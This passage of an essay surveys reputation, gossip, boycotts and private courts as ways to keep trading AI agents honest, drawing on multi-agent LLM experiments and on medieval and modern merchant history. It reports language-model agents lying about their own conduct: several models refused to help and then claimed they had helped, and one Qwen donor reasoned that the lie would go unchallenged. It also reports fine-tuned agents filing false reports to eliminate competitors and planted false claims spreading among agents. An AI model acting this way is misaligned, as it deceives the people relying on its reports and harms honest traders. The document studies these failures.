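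If these results carry over to newer models, a capable agent's honesty would depend on whether news of its conduct reaches future customers and whether it expects to need those customers, so an operator could not count on it to be honest by default.

### A market with reviews

A second experiment was closer to ordinary trade. Six sellers and six buyers met in changing pairs, and buyers wrote public reviews. Sellers charged 3 for a customised product and 1 for a standard one, and providing high quality cost them 1 more for either product. A customised product was worth 6 to the buyer if its quality was high and 3 if it was low. A standard product was worth 3 if its quality was high and 2 if it was low. The gains, after prices and costs, were as follows.

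| Seller's gain, buyer's gain | Buyer chooses customised | Buyer chooses standard |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single sale, the seller always gains 1 by cutting quality. A buyer who foresees this chooses the standard product, so each side gets 1 when they could have had 2 and 3.

With reviews, the share of high-quality products among DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner agents rose from 11% to 99%, the share of customised purchases rose from 8% to 95%, and average discounted gains more than doubled. GPT-4o Mini, which had been very generous in the donation game, supplied high quality only 13% of the time even with reviews. Sellers using o4-mini supplied high quality 82% of the time without reviews, so this reasoning model did not simply follow its incentives.

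A seller has reason to protect its reputation only if buyers will pay for it, and good reviews did not always attract buyers. With reviews, Kimi's sellers supplied high quality 99% of the time, but buyers chose the customised product in only 38% of cases. The sellers earned an average of 0.76 per round, compared with 1.05 without reviews, although the margins of error overlap.

### Cheats, liars and bare signals

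Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always refused to help and never sent messages. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. In a harder test, two colluding agents always refused, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. The honest agents still did better than the liars with most models, though not all. An agent could compare the public messages with its own experience. For example, if an agent had helped one of the liars and then read that liar's claim that it had refused, it knew the liar's other accusations were suspect.

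Some agents also gave false accounts, through lies or errors, without being told to. One Gemini agent publicly thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and one Qwen agent condemned a donor who had helped it.

The results were worse when donors could publish their own account of their conduct. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini continued to cooperate and almost always told the truth. But cooperation fell from 69% to 0% with Qwen, from 94% to 15% with LLaMA, and from 73% to 22% with Kimi. These agents often refused to help and then claimed to have helped. One Qwen donor reasoned that the recipient would contradict it, but that readers might not know whom to believe in a first round with no history. The collapse in three of eight models is a serious weakness, especially since real sellers nearly always advertise their own record. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless consider the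 system robust because most models kept cooperating.

Another test replaced the written messages with a 0 or 1. When nobody told the agents what the digits meant, cooperation fell from 98% to 20% with o4-mini and from 73% to 3% with Kimi. When all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, four models cooperated at least 99% of the time. The other four did worse than with written messages, but five runs per model are too few to be sure of the difference. Most of the benefit of language in this game may therefore come from agents already sharing its meaning. Written reports should matter more in real trade, where a buyer may want to know whether a seller was an hour late or sent invented data.

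### The limits of the ALIGN experiments

ALIGN required every recipient to send a message, and messages were free, so it did not test whether agents would choose to report. Every agent could also read all messages in one permanent log, though each formed its own judgement. In a real market, someone would have to run such a log and could delete entries. News that travels by word of mouth reaches only some traders, and it reaches them late.

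Each population ran on a single model, so its members probably interpreted praise and criticism in the same way. The instructions described each agent as "self-interested, far-sighted, rational" and concerned only with its own payoff, and stated that a permanent public message would follow each donor's choice. In the main runs, they included an explanation of how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without that explanation, cooperation fell to 58% with LLaMA and 46% with Kimi, rose to 91% with Gemini, and stayed close to 100% with the strongest models. An operator might give its agent shorter-term goals, or goals that don't mention the future.

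The experiments were also small. In the main one, each agent decided only four times whether to help, which left little time for the agents to isolate a cheat or for a false accusation to spread. The agents could not change names. If a cheat could have returned under a new name after each refusal, it would have had no accusations against it, and every donor following the strategy in the proof would have helped it.

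### False reports against competitors

In ALIGN, ordinary recipients had little to gain from lying. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied what agents report when an accusation can remove a competitor. The agents marketed products on simulated social media, competed to give the better chatbot answers, or fished in a shared lake. They had to follow rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report anyone who broke them. In the simplest version, one report removed the accused agent for the rest of the game.

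Half the agents in each population were "bad". Some of these had received extra training on harmful medical advice or insecure code. This training was unrelated to the games, but in the marketing and chatbot games these agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents did, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. Good agents lost their places nearly as fast as bad ones.

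In the fishing game, the same specially trained agents reported mostly accurately. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent has reason to report the real offenders. A marketing agent, by contrast, benefits from the removal of any competitor, whether or not that competitor broke the rules. This suggests that gossip is more trustworthy when the speaker suffers from the misconduct it reports and gains nothing from the removal of an honest trader. A cheated buyer is usually in that position, unlike a competing seller. But the incentive can fail: when the researchers instructed the bad agents to win at all costs, those agents filed so many false reports that the fishing game collapsed within three rounds.

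Ye and Steinhardt's best remedy gives each reporter a reputation of its own. A small language model checks some reports, and the reporter's reliability after v valid and f false ones is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets the severity of the penalty. A new reporter starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report lowers this to 1/3, and the reporter needs six valid reports to recover. Two false reports lower it to 1/6, and recovery takes eighteen. Escalation matters because a fixed penalty would let an agent mix true and false reports forever and still keep some influence. Unreliable reporters gradually lose the power to trigger a check.

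This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of game and type of bad agent. Removing any agent that filed a false report worked better in some combinations, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake. Both methods depend on a checker that everyone accepts, which pure gossip lacks. Checking also costs money, and checking an eight-cent analysis could easily cost more than the analysis.

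### Lies that outlast the liar

A false report can keep doing harm after its source has gone. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 540 invented claims in populations of language-model agents. A few agents promoted each claim in messages and in articles on a simulated web. The other agents read their neighbours' messages, searched the web and consulted their own memories before deciding whether to accept the claim. Those that accepted it published supporting articles, which looked like evidence to the agents that later found them.

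Up to 96% of the honest agents accepted the liars' claims. When the researchers removed the liars but left the articles and memories in place, acceptance barely declined. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general warnings issued in advance, but even the best result left acceptance at 27.8%, down from 84.4%. The claims were about general facts rather than traders' conduct, so the agents could not check them against their own dealings. A buyer can test a rumour about a seller by placing a small order, but if the rumour is damaging, most buyers will go elsewhere and never find out that it was false.

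False praise can work the same way. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in which paid services filled the web with articles about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice. In the simulated gossip networks of *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026), an agent that never told the truth typically ended with a reputation for honesty of about 0.4, when an accurate score would have been 0.

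Agreement among several agents is weak evidence if they all rely on the same source. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, someone emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents checked by asking the chat account that might have been stolen, and each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation. They were right to reject the email, but their check would have produced the same result if the warning had been true. Ten bad reviews of a seller may likewise stem from one complaint.

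### How far gossip should travel

Wider gossip reaches more potential customers, but it also spreads mistakes and makes punishment harsher. Wu and Silva varied how far gossip travelled among agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards and use no language. Fifteen agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 rounds in randomly drawn groups of five, with the payoffs from the first table of this report. Each agent formed opinions of those it had seen and averaged them with the opinions of others within a set distance. The agents learned to cheat when there was no reputation, but with it they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, however far the gossip travelled.

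The design makes this result less surprising. The researchers added each agent's reputation, a number from −1 to 1, to its reward. An honest agent with a perfect reputation and honest partners got 2 + 1 = 3 per round, while a lone cheat with the worst reputation got 3 − 1 = 2. Honesty brought a higher reward even if nobody refused to deal with a cheat. The reward used the whole population's average opinion of an agent, whether or not agents had shared their opinions. The experiment also assumed that gossip was truthful, which Wu and Silva acknowledge as a limitation.

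The reach of gossip mattered more in a second game, in which ten agents gathered apples that grew back only if some were left, and could temporarily knock each other out of play. Agents without reputation picked the field bare and ended with about 50 apples each, while those with it gathered more than 110. They gathered the most when opinions reached everyone, but population-wide gossip also produced the most unequal results. Wu and Silva suggest that once everyone could identify an agent with a bad reputation, others repeatedly knocked it out, which left it little chance to recover. Gossip limited to nearby agents kept most of the gain in apples without the extra inequality.

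## Exclusion: refusing to deal with a known cheat

News about a cheat protects other traders only if they act on it. Under exclusion, members of a community refuse to deal with anyone who has cheated any of them. A seller that meets each buyer only once has little reason to fear retaliation by a single victim, but exclusion means it would also lose sales to the other members.

Exclusion only requires other traders to refuse to deal with the cheat, so they can use it even against an operator nobody can find, whereas a fine requires someone who can collect it and a cheat who owns something within reach. However, the penalty from exclusion is the value of the trade the cheat would otherwise have done, rather than an amount that someone sets. Exclusion can therefore ruin an established seller over a minor offence, but it costs almost nothing to a seller that was about to leave the market.

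Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, separates two kinds of private enforcement that scholars often confuse. Ordinary commercial arbitration works because a court will enforce the result, while the other kind relies on community pressure instead of a court. One of Richman's examples is the ranchers of Shasta County, California, who set aside the county's property law and enforced their own rules through gossip and scorn. Shunning an unknown operator over eight cents would also have to rely on community pressure. Economists' favourite historical example of such enforcement is a group of eleventh-century Mediterranean merchants, though historians dispute whether those merchants managed without courts.

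### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, and they traded from Spain to Constantinople. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could save himself a voyage by having a trader in Palermo sell his goods. But that trader could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Nearly everything known about these merchants comes from a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue, where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. The papers include hundreds of business letters.

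The economic historian Avner Greif argued from these letters that the Maghribis kept their agents honest through what he called a coalition. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) combines the historical records with a game-theoretic model of the coalition. Members hired only other members as agents, shared news of each other's conduct by letter, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. An agent hired by a known cheat could cheat him without getting a bad name. Simple standing, one of the rules for judging conduct described earlier, similarly lets traders refuse to help a cheat without penalty.

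In Greif's model, even a merchant whom the cheat never harmed has a selfish reason to refuse to hire him. Without that reason, such a coalition would seem to face second-order free riding, because a merchant in Tunisia, for example, might find the cheat skilled and available and would appear to gain by hiring him.

### Why a boycott can enforce itself

In the model, a merchant entrusts goods to an agent each season. The agent can steal them, so he stays honest only if his future wages are worth more to him than the theft. The merchant therefore pays the agent more than he could earn elsewhere, so that the agent has something to lose if dismissed. How much more the merchant must pay depends on how easily a dismissed cheat can find another job.

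In a simplified version, suppose that stealing the goods gains the agent 100, his discount factor is 0.9, and he earns nothing when unemployed. Each season there is a 20% chance that his job ends for a reason unrelated to his conduct, such as the merchant's bankruptcy. An honest agent who loses his job this way finds another at once, so he earns the wage w every season, which is worth w/(1 − 0.9), or 10w, today. If nobody ever hires a cheat again, an agent who steals gets 100 and nothing afterwards. An agent does at least as well by staying honest if 10w ≥ 100, so a wage of 10 is enough to deter theft.

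Now suppose that other merchants sometimes forgive. Each season they hire an unemployed cheat with probability h, and then treat him like anyone else. Let V = 10w be the value of having a job and U the value of being an unemployed cheat. Then

U = hV + (1 − h) × 0.9U,

and the agent stays honest if V ≥ 100 + 0.9U. Solving the two gives a minimum wage of 100 × (0.1 + 0.9h).

| Chance each season that a dismissed cheat is hired | Wage that keeps an agent honest |
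|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 55 |
| 100% | 100 |

If a shipment brings the merchant 40 before he pays the agent, he keeps 30 when the boycott is complete and 21 when a cheat has a small chance of finding work each season. If that chance is one half, no wage the merchant can afford will keep an agent honest, so the trade doesn't take place.

Suppose everyone else boycotts a known cheat and one merchant considers hiring him. An honest agent expects to find new work whenever his job ends, but the cheat knows he will not. Each season the cheat has a 20% chance of losing this job and never getting another, so at wage w the job is worth only w/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or w/0.28, to him. He stays honest only if w is at least 28. The merchant would keep 12 from the shipment by hiring the cheat and 30 by hiring an honest agent, so he makes more by joining the boycott. Greif (2012) points out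 in *The Maghribi traders* that the merchant has this incentive even if cheats are by nature no more dishonest than anyone else, and even if nobody punishes a merchant who breaks the boycott.

Whether merchants refuse to hire a known cheat depends on what they expect of each other. If they think that others will hire him as readily as an honest agent, he has just as much to lose and needs no higher wage to stay honest, so nobody has a reason to refuse him. Greif calls the expectation of a boycott "collectivist" and the expectation that only people close to the victim will react "individualistic". The model shows that a boycott can sustain itself once merchants expect it, but it doesn't explain how they come to expect it.

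The same reasoning applies to the eight-cent bargain. An honest seller with a steady flow of customers and a discount factor of 0.99 needs a margin of only 8 × 0.01, or 0.08 cents, per job if every buyer would shun it after one theft. A seller that everyone already shuns, and that will meet this buyer only once, has no later sale to protect, so it would need a margin of the full eight cents. That is impossible if the analysis costs anything to produce. A buyer's agent therefore has an even stronger selfish reason to refuse a known cheat than a Maghribi merchant had, provided that the agent knows the seller's record and expects other buyers to act on it.

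### What the letters show

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reread the documents and concluded that no such coalition had existed. In their view, the Maghribis used courts as other merchants did, and often did business with outsiders. They also argue that news travelled too slowly, and was disputed too often, for a whole community to punish a cheat. For example, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died.

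The critics have substantial evidence that Maghribi traders used courts. Moshe Gil, who published 818 of the merchants' letters and papers, concluded that their business associations were generally based on a deed drawn up by a court. Traders sued over unpaid loans in Jewish courts and recorded debts in Muslim ones, and the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Greif replies that none of this shows that courts could control a distant agent. By his count, the critics' sources contain only four legal disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents, all in Jewish courts. In one, a merchant in Alexandria formed a partnership in about 1075 and heard nothing from his partner for years. He began proceedings in 1085, after learning that his partner was in Fustat.

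Greif himself points out that a small number of lawsuits can't settle the matter, because a court that everyone fears would also hear few cases. The threat of a boycott may likewise keep agents honest without leaving any trace in the letters.

Greif is more convincing than Edwards and Ogilvie about outsiders. Edwards and Ogilvie give many examples of partnerships with Muslims, including a flax merchant who employed numerous Muslim agents. But Greif finds that their references identify at most ten Muslim agents and partners, while the letters name at least 550 associates. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese agents carried at least 18% of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents. The model also allows merchants to hire a few outsiders when the profit is high enough to cover the higher wage.

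The dispute over collective punishment mainly concerns five cases. The best known involves Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem who complained in a letter in 1055 that everyone was accusing him of taking a Maghribi's money. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily cut ties with Abun and resumed business only after he paid compensation. Edwards and Ogilvie print the letter in full. It names one merchant, in Fustat, who had stopped answering Abun, and it mentions neither Sicily nor compensation. Four years later, Abun was doing business with that merchant again.

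Greif's reply does not restore the compensation to the story, and his case for Sicily is that Abun's correspondent had family there and would have passed on the news. But he adds a later letter in which Abun complained that nobody in the region would become his trading partner. The historian Jessica Goldberg concluded that Abun cleared his name but still had little success in keeping or extending his network. This is good evidence that people outside the quarrel avoided him, but it is far from showing that the whole community boycotted him.

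In another case, from about 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused Yahya, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping money Yahya owed him. When a power of attorney against Yahya arrived, people turned hostile and those who owed money to his late father's estate stopped paying. A judge then examined the document and calmed people down. Edwards and Ogilvie stress that a legal document set off the pressure and a judge ended it. Greif stresses that the merchant had already appealed to the court several times without getting his money, and had threatened to expose Yahya to Jewish communities in east and west. Both readings can be right if the court made the accusation public and the traders imposed the penalty. However, the case is a weaker example of communal discipline because debtors have their own reason to believe an accusation that excuses them from paying.

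Greif answers the objection about slow news by saying that a boycott doesn't require everyone to know of every theft. A merchant only needs to be able to find out about an agent before hiring him. This would be far easier for AI agents, which can look up a record instantly. Faster news would not have helped with the disputed reports, however. Khalluf, a Palermo merchant, told his partner that he would never have joined him if he had listened to what people said. Greif reads this as regret at having ignored a warning, but it also shows that a merchant could hear bad reports about a man and hire him anyway.

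The two sides have since moved closer than their language suggests. In the 2012 journal version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie still rejected the coalition but accepted that some of the traders had formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. Greif says that courts publicised misconduct, helped to define it, and handled some disputes over debts and accounts. The letters support the view that a Maghribi trader with a bad name lost business with people he had never harmed. They don't document a complete boycott, and courts were always nearby. The Maghribis are therefore weak evidence that exclusion could support trade between AI agents whose operators no court can reach.

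One of the four lawsuits also shows that people who expect to leave the trade are the hardest to deter. A merchant sent his brother to Fustat with a large quantity of goods, and the brother gave up trade to study with an alchemist. Greif notes that the brother saw his future in alchemy, so he had little reason to care whether merchants would hire him again. An operator that plans to shut down its agent next week likewise has little reason to care whether others will deal with that agent again.

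### AI agents that cut ties

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested exclusion among language-model agents with a system called RepuNet. After each meeting, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and scores it from −1 to 1. It also assesses how others are likely to see its own conduct. It then decides whether to keep dealing with the partner and whether to gossip about it. An agent that hears gossip rates its credibility, updates its opinion, and may cut an existing tie. The researchers ask the model to make each of these decisions instead of using a fixed formula.

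Each population had 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The researchers described some as self-interested and others as cooperative, and the agents began with no ties at all. They played one of three games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Mutual honesty brought each side 3 and mutual cheating 1, while a lone cheat got 5 and its victim 0.
- **Energy saving.** Agents chose whether to join a voluntary programme that reduced a community's electricity use at some inconvenience to themselves. They could change their minds after every five rounds of conversation.
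- **Investment.** A trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee could then honour the agreement or break it.

The researchers ran each game five times. They repeated the runs without gossip, without reputation, and without either. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
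|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents with good reputations gradually formed dense clusters and left the others with few ties. The result also held for two other models in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

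The experiment does not show how much exclusion itself contributed. Removing reputation also removed the step in which agents considered how others saw them, and that step alone could make a model behave better. Ren and colleagues did not test agents that kept reputations but could not cut ties, which would have isolated the effect of exclusion. The results without reputation also varied greatly, with a margin of error of 34 percentage points around the 26% in the investment game.

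Gossip made little difference in RepuNet, but in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, cooperation mostly disappeared without it. This is probably because RepuNet's 20 agents could meet repeatedly and remember past encounters, while Zhu's agents never met the same partner twice and had no record other than gossip. A worldwide market in eight-cent jobs is closer to Zhu's design.

RepuNet agents also preferred to share good news. In the energy game, about 90% of their gossip was positive, and the most discussed agents had the best reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with the way people gossip. This preference is a weakness in a community that relies on exclusion, because a boycott depends on warnings. Buyers who hear only praise can favour sellers with many recommendations, but they can't distinguish a cheat that nobody mentions from an honest newcomer.

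### Whether buyers look at the record

RepuNet prompted its agents to think about reputation after every meeting. An ordinary buying agent, working to finish a task, may not check a seller's past unless told to. If few buyers check, a cheat keeps most of its customers and the margin required to keep sellers honest rises, as it does in Greif's model when merchants rehire cheats.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace experiments (2025) suggest that this risk is real. In that simulated market, customers' agents searched for businesses, messaged the businesses' agents, and paid. All the models had a strong tendency to accept the first proposal they received, which gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly over offering better quality. A buyer that takes the first acceptable offer has little use for a seller's record, and a cheat can respond as quickly as an honest seller.

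More recent experiments have had mixed results. The models that Jung and colleagues tested responded to a partner's score when the researchers showed it to them, but in Zhu and colleagues' review market, buyers run by Kimi often failed to reward sellers who had good reviews. Neither experiment tested whether an agent would look for a record or pay to see one.

An operator can put a conventional program between the agent and its wallet to block any payment to a seller with a bad record, instead of relying on the model to refuse. A low price or a persuasive message then can't lead the agent to break the boycott, but the agent also can't make an exception when the record is wrong.

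### Mistaken bans

Richman argues that scholars have overrated private ordering partly because they overlook the downsides of private enforcement. The most obvious downside of exclusion is that it can punish traders who did nothing wrong. If one bad report is enough for a permanent ban, and one honest job in a thousand produces a false report, a seller that does a thousand honest jobs has a 63% chance of being banned. A human merchant might take years to complete that many jobs, but a busy agent could do it in a day.

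Mistakes also weaken the incentive to be honest, because an honest trader who expects to be banned anyway has less to lose by cheating. In the example based on Greif's model, a complete boycott kept an agent honest at a wage of 10. If an honest agent runs a 5% risk each season of a permanent false ban, his job is worth w/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), and the wage must rise to 14.5 to keep him honest. Merchants must pay the higher wage to every agent, including those whom nobody accuses.

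Shorter bans do less harm to the innocent but deter cheating less. If merchants shun a cheat for five seasons and then hire him back at once, the wage that keeps agents honest rises from 10 to about 21, even with no false accusations. With a ten-season ban, it rises to about 15. The right length therefore depends on how often accusations are wrong, which a community may not know.

A community could instead let an accused trader return after compensating the victim, as Greif says the Maghribis did. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that a merchant may then gain compensation by making a false accusation. Greif's original model leaves this out because only agents can cheat in it. The letters contain several accusations that the accused blamed on competitors. One trader in Tunisia said that rivals had spread baseless rumours to drive him out of the city.

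The accuser's own reputation gives the accused some protection. In the dispute over Yahya, the head of the local Jewish community reassured him that his accuser was known for such claims and that people remembered them. Ye and Steinhardt apply the same idea to AI agents by scoring reporters.

AI agents may also be less forgiving of a wrongly accused trader than the Maghribis were. Khalluf heard the talk about his partner and joined him anyway, and other traders with damaged names could hope to find someone like Khalluf. If thousands of buying agents run on the same model and read the same report, they will probably reach the same conclusion, so a seller that one agent wrongly rejects could lose them all at once. Without customers, it could not do the honest work that would restore its record. Abun's difficulties after clearing his name suggest that a correction may not be enough even when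 people accept it. A hearing before the ban would help, if the community has someone its members trust to judge.

### Closed groups and newcomers

Exclusion also affects traders whom nobody has accused of cheating. In Greif's model, a merchant has to pay an outsider more than a member, because an outsider doesn't expect other members to hire him later and so has less to lose by cheating. With the numbers used above, an outsider with no other income at stake would need a wage of 28, the same as a known cheat. A merchant may therefore hire only members because they cost him less, without feeling any hostility towards outsiders.

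Hiring only its own members can keep a group out of profitable trade. According to Greif, the Maghribis considered trade with the Christian world highly profitable, yet they did not employ the Italian Jewish traders who were active there. Greif also argues that such closed networks held back the growth of trade between strangers, which the Genoese legal system encouraged. Edwards and Ogilvie reject this explanation of the Maghribis' decline and point instead to the rise of European naval power and to a Muslim merchants' association that obtained a legal monopoly in the early thirteenth century. The long-term harm is disputed, but the higher cost of hiring an outsider follows directly from the model.

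Greif notes that a boycott loses its force if members deal with many outsiders, since a cheat can then find work among people who don't take part in it. A community of agents faces a similar problem if its members can buy from outside sellers that ignore its records. It may be tempted to shun members who do so as a defence against cheats, but this restricts competition and can conflict with antitrust law.

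When agents can easily take new names, an honest new seller has the same empty record as a cheat returning under a different name. Buyers who turn away everyone without a history exclude both, so honest newcomers can't get the first job that would start their record. This problem didn't arise in RepuNet because all 20 agents started together and each could build a reputation from the first round.

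Buyers can limit the risk by starting newcomers on small orders. In the model, the margin needed to keep a seller honest is proportional to what it could steal, so an order one-tenth the size needs one-tenth the margin. A merchant with a shipload of flax could test a new agent with a single bale. A buyer of eight-cent analyses can't shrink its first order as much, because the full order is already so small.

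## Private codes and private judges

Buyers can punish a breach by excluding the seller, but they may disagree about whether delivering an eight-cent analysis an hour late is a breach. A trading community can settle the question with a private code, its own written or customary rules on what counts as performance, breach and remedy.

A code can also settle disputed facts. If the buyer says rows were missing and the seller says the file was complete, other traders can't tell which is lying. The code can make one record, such as a time-stamped copy of the file, decisive and name someone to examine it. That judge can order a remedy milder than exclusion. A seller that refunds the eight cents can keep trading, so one bad job doesn't destroy an otherwise reliable business.

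A private judge has no officers to collect the refund, however, so the loser has to have some reason to pay.

### The law merchant model

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) gives the best-known explanation of why the loser of a case before a private judge would pay. Its example is the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Merchants there often showed samples and sold promises to deliver goods of the same quality later. By the time a buyer found that the goods were poor, the seller might have left for good.

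In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody knows anything about a new partner's past. With no other source of information, everyone cheats. The economists then add a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps a list of unpaid judgments. Each trade has six steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether its partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and each chooses whether to be honest.
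3. A victim can sue at a cost of C, but only if it paid for a query in step 1.
4. The judge finds out the truth without error and orders a cheat to pay the victim J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force it to pay.
6. The judge adds any unpaid judgment to the list.

Traders refuse to deal with anyone who is on the list or has not paid for a query.

This example uses the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 1 subtracted from each so that not trading gives 0. Two honest traders then gain 1 each, while a lone cheat gains 2 and its victim loses 1. Suppose that a query costs 0.1, suing costs 0.2, the judgment is 3, and the discount factor δ is 0.9.

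A cheat that pays the judgment of 3 can keep trading and earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 in every later round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 today, so it prefers to pay. The victim expects this, so it is willing to spend 0.2 on suing. A trader considering cheating therefore expects to be sued, which means it would gain 1 by cheating and then have to pay 3.

| Step | Cost to the trader | Why a selfish trader takes it | General condition |
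|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a query | 0.1 | Without a query it can't sue, so its partner would cheat it | Q ≤ 1 |
| Deal honestly | 1 (the extra gain from cheating) | Cheating would lead to a judgment of 3 | J ≥ the extra gain |
| Sue a cheat | 0.2 | The cheat will pay 3 | J ≥ C |
| Pay a judgment | 3 | Future trade is worth 8.1 | J ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) |
| Refuse a debtor | Nothing | A debtor has no future trade to protect, so it would cheat | Always holds |

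The judgment must therefore be between 1 and 8.1. If it is below 1, cheating is profitable even after damages. If it is above 8.1, a cheat would rather leave the trade than pay, and victims who foresee this won't sue.

The system can work even when it is expensive to run. In the harshest example that Milgrom and colleagues give, cheating brings seven times the gain from honest trade, a query costs a third of that gain, suing costs three times that gain, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. Traders still stay honest if δ is at least 0.9.

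Only traders who paid for a query can sue, so each has a selfish reason to check its partner's record. A simple boycott may not provide that incentive. The query fees also support the judge when there are no disputes. In the model nobody cheats, so nobody sues, and queries are the only running cost.

If queries were free, δ would have to be at least 1/2, the same threshold as for two traders who keep meeting. A fee of 0.1 raises the threshold to about 0.53. A judge with a list of unpaid debts can therefore replace a community in which everyone sees everything, for a small fee.

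In the eight-cent bargain, the seller earns one cent from an honest job and eight from sending junk. With a query fee of a tenth of a cent and a δ of 0.99, its future trade is worth about 89 cents. Any judgment from 7 to 89 cents would deter it from cheating, as long as suing cost the buyer less than the award. No human judge could hear a case for so little money, but a program might. A judgment of 50 cents for an eight-cent loss would pay for a more careful hearing, but it would also tempt buyers to make false claims. The model leaves out this danger because it assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

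### A judge who takes bribes

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a corrupt judge who demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to report an unpaid judgment against the trader if the bribe is refused. The victim has no way to warn others.

Such threats can still fail. Suppose every trader expects a judge who gets one bribe to demand another each time. A trader that pays then has no profitable future, so its best plan is to cheat its current partner and leave. In the example, this earns it 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, minus the bribe. A trader that refuses misses one round of trade but keeps a future worth 8.1, so it refuses, and the judge loses a query fee and gains nothing. For traders to refuse however small the bribe, future trade must be worth at least 1.9, which raises the minimum δ from about 0.53 to 0.68.

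A bribe from a guilty trader is harder to prevent, because both sides gain from it. If the judge hides an unpaid judgment, the debtor can cheat a new victim for 1.9 and share the proceeds with the judge. The judge's honest income from that trade is at most the two query fees, or 0.2. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the hardest kind of corruption to deter, and they don't solve it. A public list that the judge can't edit would stop the judge from hiding old judgments, but a cheat could still buy a favourable verdict before a judgment was listed.

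### What historians say about the fairs

Milgrom and colleagues present their model as a simplification of history. They write that merchants had developed their own law by the end of the eleventh century, that it gave much of Europe uniform standards, and that it worked "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts". Historians have disputed each part of this account.

In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. Ogilvie is blunter in a column that appeared on Naked Capitalism as *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), where she says the fairs had no private judges but had their own public court.

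Commercial customs and rules also differed considerably between towns and fairs, and merchants were largely subject to local control. *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (Sachs, 2005) bases these findings on the court rolls of the fair of St Ives in England, the most extensive that survive from the period.

Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015), traces the idea of a universal merchant law mainly to a political quarrel in seventeenth-century England. The phrase "law merchant" had appeared there in the late thirteenth century, but it referred to special procedures in certain courts, open to local people as well as travelling merchants. Around 1619 the lawyer John Davies, writing in support of King James I against parliament's allies, claimed that this law was the same in all countries. A popular commercial manual by Gerard Malynes spread a similar idea from 1622, and later lawyers and historians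 repeated it. Kadens searched medieval and early modern merchants' manuals in six languages and found none that set out a body of customary sales law for long-distance traders. Before about 1150, most traders sold directly to consumers, so they had little need for special rules among merchants.

These objections weaken the historical claim more than the model. Milgrom and colleagues accept that the judge might be a local official, and they describe fairs that jailed cheats and admitted only merchants in good standing. Their model depends on the judge having no power over someone who has gone home, and a public court could lack that power too. But the fairs are not evidence that merchants could manage without a state, because a cheat who was still at the fair risked prison, which no marketplace for AI agents can threaten.

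### The New York diamond dealers

The evidence for a private code is much better in the modern diamond trade. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States.

The dealers had good reasons to avoid the courts. A lawsuit in New York could take three years, and many dealers had so little spare cash that one large unpaid debt could stop their business. Courts were reluctant to compensate a dealer for lost profits, which depend on the dealer's skill and contacts and are hard to prove. The trade also valued secrecy, and a trial would have made its dealings public.

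The club's code defined a bargain precisely. A handshake with the words "mazel u'broche" was binding. A buyer could also make an offer by sealing the stone in an envelope, writing the terms on it and signing across the seal. The offer normally stood until one o'clock the next day. A buyer who regretted the offer might try to avoid the seller until then, so the rules allowed the seller to write an acceptance on the envelope and have a club director certify the time. When traders made a deal on the trading floor, a club employee usually weighed the stone and issued a slip, which was conclusive evidence of the weight in any dispute.

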